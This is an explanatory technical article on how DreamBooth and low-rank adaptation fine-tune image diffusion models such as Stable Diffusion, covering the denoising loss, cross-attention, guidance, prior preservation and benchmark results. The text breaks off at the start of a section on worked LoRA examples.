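# How DreamBooth and low-rank adaptation add, alter and remove concepts in image diffusion models

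## Text-to-image diffusion models and the parts that fine-tuning changes

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most of the well-known ones are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures during training. They make a new picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Training such a model from scratch takes a vast number of captioned images, but a user can continue training a finished model on a handful of pictures so that it draws their own dog, or imitates one illustrator, on request.

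Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specific set of data. In this literature, a concept is anything visual that a prompt can call up, such as a person, an object, a style or a kind of content. Two common ways to add a concept are DreamBooth, which ties a subject to a rare word, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to frozen weights. Similar training can also erase a concept. All of these methods reuse or modify the training step that built the original model, so it helps to understand that step first.

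### One training step

The description below follows *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Its design became Stable Diffusion, the model family used in most published experiments on fine-tuning.

1. Take a picture $x$ and its caption $y$. An encoder compresses the picture into a latent $z$, a much smaller grid of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the picture almost perfectly. In early Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, 48 times fewer numbers in all.
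2. Pick a noise level $t$ at random, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape as the latent, and mix the two: $z_t = a_t z + b_t \epsilon$. At low noise levels $a_t$ is near 1 and the picture is mostly intact. At the highest level almost nothing of it remains.
3. Run the caption through a text encoder, which turns it into a list of vectors $\tau(y)$.
4. Give the denoising network the noisy latent, the noise level and the encoded caption. Its output is an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
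5. Measure how far the estimate is from the noise that went in, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the gap.

The measure in the last step is the squared error, averaged over pictures, captions, noise draws and noise levels:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

This is the denoising loss. It trains the network to match pictures to captions only indirectly, since it has no term for that match or for beauty. When the noise is heavy, the caption is one of the few remaining clues to what the picture was, so a network that uses the caption makes smaller errors than one that ignores it.

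The compression in step 1 reduces the computation required. Rombach and colleagues point out that most bits of a digital image encode detail that people cannot perceive, and that the strongest diffusion models working directly on pixels took roughly 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single V100 graphics card to train. A diffusion model that works on latents leaves the imperceptible detail to the decoder.

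Some papers, including *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), write the loss with the network predicting the clean picture instead of the noise. Given $z_t$ and an estimate of the noise, we can solve the mixing formula for the clean latent, $\hat{z} = (z_t - b_t \epsilon_\theta)/a_t$. The squared error of this estimate is the squared error of the noise estimate times $(b_t/a_t)^2$, so the two losses differ only in how they weight the noise levels.

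To generate a picture, the software starts from a latent of pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

Stable Diffusion generates an image using a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. In the early versions, the denoising network has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million. Fine-tuning mostly changes the denoising network. The decoder doesn't receive the prompt or determine what a latent depicts, so people who want to add or remove a concept usually leave it unchanged.

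### How the words reach the picture

The denoising network of early Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent in stages, expands it again, and passes detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Rombach and colleagues inserted cross-attention layers into it at several depths. The words of the prompt influence the image through these layers, and much of the later argument about where a new concept is stored concerns three matrices inside them.

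Before they arrive there, the words have already changed form. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a learned vector for each, and processes these vectors together, so that the vector for "clock" in "a yellow clock" also carries some trace of "yellow". In a cross-attention layer, each position in the latent then produces a query, and each token produces a key and a value:

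$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's internal representation of the noisy latent at that depth, and the three $W$ matrices are trained weights. The layer combines them as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^T$ scores every image position against every token. The softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the correspondingly weighted average of the values. Suppose the prompt is "a yellow clock in the jungle". A position where a clock is taking shape might put most of its weight on "clock" and some on "yellow", while one near the edge puts more on "jungle".

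A word's key determines where in the image the word acts, and its value determines what it contributes there. $W_K$ and $W_V$ take only the text as input, while $W_Q$ takes only the image. Changing $W_K$ and $W_V$ therefore changes how words affect the image without altering the layers that process the image alone.

That separation is incomplete, because the U-Net's self-attention layers, in which image positions exchange information with one another, also hold visual knowledge. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar pictures of a car from different prompts and mapped what each kind of layer contributed. Self-attention contributed to the car's features whether or not the prompt contained the word "car", while the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word. One pair of pictures is more an illustration than a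 measurement, but it explains why they call cross-attention a "gateway to the prompt", and why blocking its response to a word may not remove the visual knowledge associated with that word.

### Classifier-free guidance

A model that simply follows its noise estimates tends to produce pictures that fit the prompt loosely. Nearly all Stable Diffusion images come from a modified procedure, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, they replace the condition with an empty one in a random fraction of the steps (10 percent in several early versions of Stable Diffusion). The same network thereby learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. During generation the software runs it both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference:

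$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The first term is the estimate without a prompt, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula gives the prompted estimate, and above 1 it overshoots that estimate. For example, if one entry of the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, far above both of the network's estimates.

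This helps because, by Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(z_t|c)/p(z_t)$ is proportional to $p(c|z_t)$, the probability that a noisy picture belongs to the prompt. The difference in the bracket, with its sign reversed, therefore points in the direction that raises this probability. Ho and Salimans caution that the argument holds for exact estimates and only loosely for a real network. In practice, they found that more guidance gives better individual pictures but less variety among them. Reversing the sign in front of the bracket pushes a picture away from the prompt, and one family of erasure methods trains the weights to produce this push.

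The scale has two notations. Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$ that equals $s - 1$. Hugging Face's documentation page *Krea 2* follows the same convention, so its recommended setting of 4.5 corresponds to $s = 5.5$ in the formula above. The page also covers a distilled version of the model, which was trained to need 8 steps instead of 28 and runs with guidance switched off.

### From the U-Net to the transformer

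Current open models have mostly dropped the U-Net. *DiTailed* (2026) traces the change to the Diffusion Transformer, which showed that a standard transformer, the architecture of large language models, could do the denoising. For text-to-image work, the influential step was Stable Diffusion 3. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the network through cross-attention is not ideal. Their model cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2 cells, treats each patch as a token, appends the text tokens, and lets the whole sequence attend to itself. Text and image tokens therefore influence each other, so the text vectors change from layer to layer in response to the emerging picture, whereas every layer of the U-Net reads the same encoded prompt.

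Esser and colleagues kept separate weights for text and image tokens. Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, describe a 2026 model that uses one set for both. They compared shared weights, separate weights and a hybrid. The hybrid did slightly better, but the differences were small, and they chose shared weights for simplicity.

The training target has also changed. These models mix the clean latent $z$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z + t\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - z$. They are strictly rectified-flow models, but *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls them diffusion models "for convenience", as does nearly everyone else. The loss is still a squared error, and a velocity estimate $v$ still gives an estimate of the clean latent, $z_t - tv$.

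Older fine-tuning recipes carry over to newer models because they need only a loss and some weights to adjust. Black Forest Labs released *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters, in October with a base version meant for fine-tuning and LoRA training tools available on the first day. Findings about particular layers carry over less directly. A transformer with shared weights has no key and value matrices that apply only to text, so the finding that a concept sits in the cross-attention keys and values has no exact counterpart there, and researchers have to test it again.

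### What a prompt cannot specify

Ruiz and colleagues tried to generate an image of a particular alarm clock with Imagen, a Google text-to-image model, using only a text description. Their prompt described a retro-style clock with a yellow body, a white face, and a yellow number three on the right of the face. Imagen did not reproduce the clock, and neither did DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model, when given a picture of it.

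*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) tested more systematically how well a text description can reproduce a particular object. Paid annotators saw four pictures of each object and were asked to describe it so that an artist could recreate it. They wrote five captions of up to 12 words and five of up to 30 for each object. Pictures generated from these captions had the most prominent features right but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern of a teapot. One skull-shaped mug was hard to describe at all.

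Part of the trouble is that a prompt matches a range of pictures. Training paired "dog" with thousands of different dogs, so the model generates a sample from that range when given the word. Adding "brown, with a white patch over the left eye" narrows the range, but many dogs still fit. More words help only as far as the network learned from its training captions to respond to such detail. Lee and colleagues train mostly on long, dense captions, so newer models presumably get closer than Imagen did. It is still hard to see what caption would specify the exact markings of one animal.

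Reference images can supply some of the details that a text prompt leaves out. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten of them alongside the text, and DALL-E 2's failures in 2022 are poor evidence of what such a model can do. Someone who wants an occasional picture of their dog may well not need fine-tuning. However, reference images don't change the model, so the user has to supply them again each time.

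In the loss, a prompt sets the input $c$, which selects among the responses the network already has. Fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$, and therefore the responses, so the same prompt afterwards gives a different picture. Gal and colleagues took an intermediate approach: they left every weight alone and searched for a new word vector, one that no existing word produces, that made the frozen model draw the object. A single vector captured a surprising amount about the object. Ruiz and colleagues object that this approach can reach only what the frozen network is able to express, so they change the network itself. Because the same weights serve every other prompt too, training on one dog can alter how the model draws all dogs.

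### What a developer gives up with the weights

Fine-tuning in this sense requires access to the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Such a model is not necessarily open source, because the training data usually stay private and a licence often restricts use. Running one no longer requires special hardware. Black Forest Labs says a compressed form of FLUX 3 Image Klein can run on 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount found in ordinary gaming computers.

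A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can check prompts before the model receives them, check pictures before users see them, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and quickly replace the model. Releasing the weights limits these controls. The model card that Krea published with Krea 2 in June 2026 says the company runs classifiers over both prompts and outputs on its hosted products, but "does not control downstream deployment" of the downloadable weights. The licence instead requires whoever deploys the model to filter content. Krea also reserves the right to update the weights or revoke access. That right may be legally enforceable against a licensee, but Krea cannot use it to change or remove copies people have already downloaded.

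Shipping a filter with the model does not help much. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with one that blocked sexual images, but Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public.

After a model is downloaded, only the safeguards built into its weights remain. Developers can build these in by filtering the training data. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, they removed explicit images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 hours of GPU time. Gandikota and colleagues then tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. They caution that retraining takes too much compute for anyone to establish which changes in the data caused which changes in the model. Developers can also edit the finished weights to remove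 a concept, which takes less compute. Either way, anyone who downloads the model can run the training step described above on their own pictures, including pictures of whatever the developer removed.

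## DreamBooth: tying a subject to a rare word

DreamBooth applies that training step to three to five pictures of one subject, so that the model then draws the subject whenever a prompt contains a particular rare word. Ruiz and colleagues, at Google Research and Boston University, developed it on Imagen and also ran it on Stable Diffusion. They published the method and their test pictures but not their code, as *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) points out, so most people have used other programmers' versions for Stable Diffusion.

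For a dog, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take three to five pictures of the dog, the reference set. Casual snapshots are good enough, and the background and lighting can vary.
2. Give every picture the same caption, "a [V] dog". Here [V] stands for the rare word, which the literature calls the identifier, and "dog" is the class noun.
3. Before any training, have the model generate about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a dog".
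4. Train the model for about 1,000 steps on both sets of pictures, using a loss with one term for each set.
5. Prompt the new model with phrases such as "a [V] dog in a bucket".

The training takes about five minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics card.

### The caption and the rare word

The caption leaves out the pose, the background and the colour of the fur, so the user doesn't have to write descriptions. It relies mostly on the class noun, which connects the new subject to everything the model can already draw under that name. Either the user or an image classifier can supply the noun.

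The identifier should mean as little as possible to the model before training. Ruiz and colleagues got worse results with ordinary words such as "unique" and "special", because training then has to detach the word from its old meaning before attaching it to the dog. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" can cause a similar problem. The tokenizer, which splits a prompt into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, may break the string into single letters, and the model has strong associations with those from its original training.

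DreamBooth therefore searches the tokenizer's vocabulary for rare entries and converts them back into text that a user can type. For Imagen, which uses the tokenizer of the language model T5-XXL, it samples at random from entries 5,000 to 10,000 that have three characters or fewer. One to three such tokens in a row worked well. DreamBooth reuses existing tokens, so the vocabulary doesn't grow.

The earliest public version of DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion skipped the search and used "sks", which became the usual choice. The word already has some meaning, since SKS is also the name of a Soviet rifle. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) drops the identifier because it "conveys undesirable semantics". *A Data Perspective on Enhanced Identity Preservation for Diffusion Personalization* (2023) instead uses "olis", the least-used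 token in the model's vocabulary. Ruiz and colleagues report no scores for different identifiers, so it's hard to tell how much the choice matters. They did measure the effect of the class noun, which is large.

### Training every layer, and language drift

Ruiz and colleagues got the closest likeness by training all layers of the model. In Stable Diffusion, that means the whole denoising network and, optionally, the text encoder.

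Imagen makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and enlarges it with two more diffusion models. Unless these are also fine-tuned, they can add details that the subject doesn't have. Ruiz and colleagues found that they had to fine-tune the first enlarging model for most subjects, and that fine-tuning the second helped for some. They also had to cut the noise that this training adds to the small picture from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, because the usual amount blurred fine patterns.

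Training all layers includes the ones that respond to text, which causes a problem called language drift. The term comes from research on language models. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes dialogue agents that first learn from human text, then train only for success at a task, and slowly lose the grammar and meaning of the language they started with. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) had already reported the same effect.

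The effect is narrower in an image model. As the model trains on pictures of one dog, it gradually loses the ability to draw other dogs, and the prompt "a dog" produces the dog in those pictures. Ruiz and colleagues believe they were the first to observe this in diffusion models.

"DreamBooth" describes a second problem, reduced output diversity. With only four photographs to learn from, the model tends to reproduce their poses and viewpoints, especially after long training. Unlike language drift, which affects prompts without the identifier, this problem affects prompts that include it.

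### The two-term loss

To counter both problems, Ruiz and colleagues add a second term to the denoising loss. In the notation of the previous section, and in the noise-prediction form that the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{V})\|_2^2\,\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c_{\text{class}})\|_2^2\,\right]$$

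In the first term, $z_t$ is a noisy version of a reference picture and $c_V$ is the encoded caption "a [V] dog". In the second term, $z'_{t'}$ is a noisy version of one of the 1,000 dog pictures the model generated before training, and $c_{\text{class}}$ is the encoded prompt "a dog". The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Ruiz and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights) of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Stable Diffusion and $10^{-5}$ for Imagen.

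The first term is the ordinary denoising loss on the reference set. The second is the prior-preservation loss, which penalises changes to the "prior", meaning what the model could already generate from the class noun.

Training on the model's own pictures of dogs, instead of real photographs, helps preserve what the model already means by "a dog". Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy picture, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average. For pictures that the model generated itself, the original weights already give roughly that average, so the second term changes the weights little at the start of training and more as they move away from their original values. Photographs from another source have a different average, so training on them would shift the meaning of "a dog" from the first step.

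One experiment supports this explanation. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) describes replacing the generated pictures with two collections of photographs from Flickr. This destroyed the model's prior for the class word, and the pictures it then produced had a purple tint, a sign of the damage. The evidence is qualitative and comes from one setup, but the size of the failure surprised the experimenters.

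### What each term does to "a [V] dog" and "a dog"

Suppose the dog has a white patch over its left eye. At the first training step, the network receives a noisy photograph of the dog with the caption "a [V] dog". The identifier means almost nothing yet, so the network estimates the noise as it would for any dog. Most dogs have no such patch, so the estimate is wrong around the eye, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that error, which the first term measures.

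Many adjustments would do this. The network could learn to draw the patch when the prompt contains [V], when it contains "dog", or for any prompt at all. The first term can't distinguish between these, because every reference picture has the same caption.

A toy model with two numbers shows the consequence. Let $d$ be how strongly the word "dog" produces a white patch and $v$ how strongly [V] does, and let their effects add. At the start $d = 0.1$, because a tenth of all dogs have a patch, and $v = 0$. The target for "a [V] dog" is 1, so the first term is $(d + v - 1)^2$. Its slope is the same with respect to $d$ and $v$, so training raises both equally until they add up to 1, at $d = 0.55$ and $v = 0.45$. The prompt "a [V] dog" now gives the right dog, but "a dog" has also moved halfway towards it.

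The second term adds $(d - 0.1)^2$, since a tenth of the generated dogs have a patch. Now only $d = 0.1$ and $v = 0.9$ make both terms zero. The patch has to depend on [V], the only difference between the two prompts.

In the real network, one step might pair the photograph with a generated image of a black poodle, whose prompt is "a dog". If earlier steps have made the network predict a white patch around the eye, its estimate for the poodle will be wrong there, and the second term reverses that change. Over a thousand steps, the network associates the one dog's traits with the identifier, while "dog" still covers nearly the same range of dogs as before.

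The second term contains only the prompt "a dog", so it doesn't directly protect the model's ability to draw cats, bicycles or sunsets, which depends on the same weights.

### Measuring likeness and obedience to the prompt

A personalised model has to preserve the subject's details, which Ruiz and colleagues call subject fidelity, and still follow the rest of the prompt, which they call prompt fidelity. They measure both with encoders, networks that turn a picture or a text into a vector. Vectors that point in similar directions stand for similar content. The main measure, as *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) defines it, amounts to

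$$\text{DINO score} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\,\cos\left(d(x_i),\, d(\hat{x}_j)\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are the $n$ real pictures of the subject, the $\hat{x}_j$ are the $m$ generated ones, and $d$ is an encoder called DINO. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the score is the average similarity over all pairs, with 1 as the maximum.

CLIP-I uses the same formula with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP-T measures prompt fidelity by comparing each generated picture with its prompt, using CLIP's image and text encoders.

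Ruiz and colleagues prefer DINO for measuring likeness. Two different yellow clocks could share a caption, so CLIP's training does little to separate them, whereas DINO was trained without captions to distinguish individual pictures. In one of their examples, a Textual Inversion picture scored much higher on CLIP-I than a DreamBooth picture that plainly looked more like the subject. Across their user study, though, DINO's correlation with human preference was only 0.32, against 0.27 for CLIP-I. Both scores are weak evidence about a single picture and are more useful as averages over many.

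The test set has 30 subjects. According to Google's *DreamBooth Dataset*, they fall into 15 classes, with four to six pictures of each subject. Nine subjects are dogs or cats, and 21 are objects such as backpacks, stuffed animals and sunglasses. Each subject has 25 prompts. For objects, 20 prompts specify a new setting and five change a property, such as colour. For animals, ten specify a new setting, ten add an accessory and five change a property. One test run generates four images per prompt for each subject, or 3,000 in total.

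The set contains no people, although many users want to add a person. Measuring likeness between faces also requires a different encoder. Verma, Rassin and colleagues used a face-recognition network in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) because general encoders such as CLIP cannot reliably tell two people's faces apart.

### Results against Textual Inversion

The only comparable method at the time was Textual Inversion, in which Gal and colleagues froze the model and searched for a new word vector. Ruiz and colleagues ran it with the settings Gal's team recommended.

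| | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.774 | 0.885 | – |
| DreamBooth on Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.780 | 0.255 |

The first row compares real photographs of a subject with one another. They score well below 1 because the pose, light and background differ, and Ruiz and colleagues treat their score as an upper bound for methods that don't simply copy the photographs.

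In the user study, 72 people each answered 25 questions about likeness, giving 1,800 answers about 600 pairs of pictures. Each question showed the real subject beside one picture from each method. By majority vote, the DreamBooth picture was the better likeness in 68 percent of cases and the Textual Inversion picture in 22 percent, with 10 percent undecided. In a second study of the same size, participants judged which picture fitted the prompt better, and DreamBooth led by 81 percent to 12 percent. A gap of about 0.1 in DINO or 0.05 in CLIP-T therefore corresponds to a difference people can clearly see.

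Smaller differences in score are less reliable, especially between papers. In *Preserve and Personalize*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) re-tested DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got 0.603 on DINO and 0.279 on CLIP-T, while *ShadowPEFT* (2026) lists a DINO score of 0.644. The method has the same name in all three papers, so the differences presumably come from the base model and the training settings.

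A high likeness score can also mean that a model is simply reproducing its reference pictures. Such a model will do very well on DINO and CLIP-I, which is why Diffu-LoRA calls for reading them together with CLIP-T. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization*, found this problem in DreamBooth itself. On a set of objects and pets, DreamBooth scored far higher on likeness than the other two methods they tested but had the lowest prompt fidelity. They attribute part of its lead in likeness to backgrounds, colours and textures copied from the training pictures.

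Researchers still use the 30 subjects. *Disentangling to Re-couple* (2026) reports a DINO score of 0.903 for a method that needs no training for each new subject, but its scores come from different encoders and can't be compared directly with the 2022 scores. The set is narrow, however, and *DSH-Bench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with 459 subjects in 58 categories, sorted by how hard their details are to preserve. All 19 methods tested did worse on the hard subjects, and models that could reproduce a tennis ball often failed on a camera.

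### What the class noun contributes

Ruiz and colleagues tested how much the class noun matters by training Imagen on five subjects with the correct noun, a randomly chosen wrong noun, and no noun. The DINO scores were 0.744, 0.454 and 0.303, respectively, a much larger effect than that of any other change they tested.

If the noun is wrong, the reference pictures conflict with what the model has already learned about that noun. Training on pictures of a backpack labeled "can" sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks. With no noun, the model had trouble learning the subject.

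A wrong noun did better than no noun. A plausible explanation is that even "can" links the identifier to a solid object with a surface and a shadow, and that this is more useful than starting from a token with no visual meaning. Five subjects are too few to confirm this.

### What prior preservation contributes, and where it stops

DreamBooth tested the second term of the loss by training Imagen on 15 subjects with and without it. To measure the collapse of the class, the paper generated random members of it, for instance from the prompt "a dog", and computed their DINO similarity to photographs of the subject. A high score is bad because it means that the generated dogs all resemble the dog in the photographs.

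| | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Random class members' similarity to the subject | 0.664 | 0.493 |
| Subject fidelity (DINO) | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Diversity among pictures of the subject | 0.371 | 0.391 |
| Prompt fidelity (CLIP-T) | 0.306 | 0.308 |

In the first two rows, random dogs scored 0.664 against photographs of the subject without the term, and pictures that were supposed to show the subject scored 0.712. The identifier no longer made much difference, because the whole class had moved toward the subject. With the term, the gap between the two scores grew from 0.048 to 0.191. Subject fidelity fell by 0.028, less than a third of the gap that users noticed in the comparison with Textual Inversion.

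Diversity improves slightly. Ruiz and colleagues don't report the untrained model's score, so the table doesn't show whether 0.493 is a full or partial recovery.

According to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models*, the term also slows the process down, because it requires generating 1,000 pictures in advance, and with some subjects it visibly worsened pictures of ordinary members of the class.

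Prior preservation also protects roughly only what the prompt "a dog" covers. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) trained ten models using DreamBooth with prior preservation, each on five pictures of one concept such as a lamp, a cat or a lighthouse. They then used each model to classify pictures by adding noise to a picture, trying every class name as the prompt, and choosing the name that gave the smallest denoising error.

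On CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, average accuracy fell from 81.6 percent to 75.9. Accuracy on individual classes fell far more, by as much as 64 percentage points in a set of flower pictures. Models also confused vacuum cleaners with microwaves, drills or laptops. These errors have little to do with a lamp or a cat. Laria and colleagues reversed most of the drop in average accuracy on CIFAR10 by changing the second term to keep the network's noise estimates close to the original model's.

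Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion in theory, proving that the two-term loss doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its original range of pictures. The proof assumes that training continues until the model reproduces the new data exactly, which a run of 1,000 steps doesn't do, so it doesn't show what normally happens. They also trained a small diffusion model on five clusters of points in a plane and then added a sixth. The ordinary loss preserved none of the old clusters well. Prior preservation partly kept the one cluster it covered and lost the shape of the others.

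### Three ways it fails

Ruiz and colleagues show three kinds of failure.

- **Wrong setting.** When they asked for a subject on the moon or in the International Space Station, the model sometimes failed to draw the place. They suggest that it knows such settings poorly, or that the subject and the setting rarely appeared together in its training data.
- **Setting mixed into the subject.** A backpack changed colour to suit its surroundings, for example when the prompt placed it on blue fabric.
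- **Overfitting.** When the prompt described a place like the one in the reference pictures, the model produced near copies of those pictures.

The last two fit the way the loss works. The loss is computed over the whole picture, without distinguishing the dog from the lawn. If all four photographs show the dog on a lawn, learning to draw a lawn for [V] lowers the error just as learning the dog's face does. Only variety in the reference set separates the dog from the lawn.

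Nguyen and colleagues describe a failure that the single-subject tests would miss. They trained models on a particular man under the name "sks man", then prompted for images of him shaking hands with "a man". The second man often had the first one's features. Children generated from the word "kid", which was not in the training captions, also took on some of the man's adult appearance. They call this semantic collapse, in which the identifier comes to dominate the encoded prompt and weakens the influence of the words around it.

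### Why a few pictures can suffice

Four photographs of a cat's face contain no information about how cats look from behind. Yet Ruiz and colleagues trained a model on four frontal pictures of one cat and got convincing views of it from the back, from the side and from above, with the pattern on its forehead intact where it was visible. They also dressed a dog as a police officer and as a chef. The knowledge of backs, postures and hats must come from the original training, and the reference set only has to supply what distinguishes this animal from others. (The back of the generated cat is of course a guess. It is a plausible back for such a cat, and nothing in training could make it the right one.)

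The class-noun experiment is the strongest evidence for this explanation, because it removes the link to existing knowledge while keeping the pictures the same, and likeness falls by more than half. In a smaller experiment, Ruiz and colleagues trained models on one to five pictures of a corgi and of an unusual backpack. The corgi scored 0.798 on DINO with one picture and peaked at 0.876 with four. The backpack started at 0.494 and peaked at 0.604, also with four. These results also support the explanation, because a model that has already seen many corgis has less to learn about another.

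Training time shows a similar pattern, with exceptions. *A Data Perspective on Enhanced Identity Preservation for Diffusion Personalization* lists the best number of steps for individual subjects on Stable Diffusion, at a lower learning rate than the original. One dog needed 1,000 to 3,000 steps and a backpack 6,000 to 8,000. But one cat needed as few steps as the dog and another as many as the backpack, so the number must depend on how unusual the individual is as well as on its class.

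Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the text encoder also separates the identifier's contribution from the class noun's. They encoded many prompts twice, once with "sks man" and once with "man", and subtracted the second encoding from the first. If the identifier adds a fixed identity to the class, the difference should be the same for every prompt. The differences were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 would mean they all had the same direction. They then used the original text encoder to encode prompts with the class noun but no identifier, added the average difference, and still got pictures of the subject. The encoded prompt for the subject is therefore approximately the encoded prompt for the class plus a fixed offset. The denoising network in these tests had also been fine-tuned with DreamBooth, so the offset may not contain the whole likeness.

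The model's existing knowledge does not fully explain why so few pictures are enough. Verma and colleagues estimated how many pictures of a person or art style the original training data must contain before Stable Diffusion can imitate them. They compared hundreds of people and styles that occur with different frequencies and looked for the point where imitation suddenly improves. For version 1.5, that point was 364 pictures for celebrities, 234 for politicians and 112 for classical art styles. They stress that fine-tuning is a different question, but these numbers are far higher than the four pictures used there.

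The main difference between 364 pictures and four is probably how concentrated the training is. It can't be class knowledge, because a model in its original training also has thousands of other faces to build on. A celebrity's few hundred pictures were scattered among more than two billion others, and many of them showed several people at once. In DreamBooth, 1,000 steps with one reference picture each show the model each of four pictures about 250 times, always with the same caption. That repetition teaches the model the subject, but it also makes the model overfit easily. Class knowledge explains how the model can produce more than copies of the photographs.

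## Low-rank adaptation: training a small correction to frozen weights

As Ruiz and colleagues ran it, DreamBooth changes every weight in the model, so each new subject needs its own copy of the whole network, which is several gigabytes for early Stable Diffusion. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the trained correction in a separate file, the adapter, which a user can add to the original model and later remove.

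Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft developed the method for language models (*LoRA*, 2021) because fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 produced a new set of its 175 billion parameters for every task.

### The correction

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices. A layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ and passes the result on. Full fine-tuning can change every number in $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and learns an update of a restricted form:

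$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is a small number that the user picks before training, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

The effect is easier to see if we split the product into $r$ parts, pairing each row $a_i$ of $A$ with the matching column $b_i$ of $B$:

$$Wx = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} (a_i \cdot x)\,b_i$$

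The number $a_i \cdot x$ measures how much of one pattern the input contains. The layer multiplies $b_i$ by this number and adds the result to its output. At rank 4, the correction depends on only four patterns in the input and is always a weighted sum of four vectors.

Before training, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros, so their product is zero and training starts from exactly the original model. If $G$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $W$, the slope is $\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^T$ for $B$ and $\frac{\alpha}{r}B^TG$ for $A$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the first step changes only $B$, and $A$ begins to change in the second. Starting both matrices at zero would also give the original model, but both slopes would then stay at zero and neither matrix could learn anything.

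Hu and colleagues included the factor $\alpha/r$ so that they could change the rank without searching for a new learning rate each time. They note that with Adam, the usual training algorithm, raising $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as raising the learning rate, so they set $\alpha$ to the first rank they tried and did not change it afterwards. Many current recipes set $\alpha = r$, which makes the factor 1.

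In principle LoRA can correct any matrix in a network. Hu and colleagues applied it only to the attention layers, which have four matrices each (for queries, keys, values and the output), and in most experiments they corrected only the query and value matrices.

### Two worked examples

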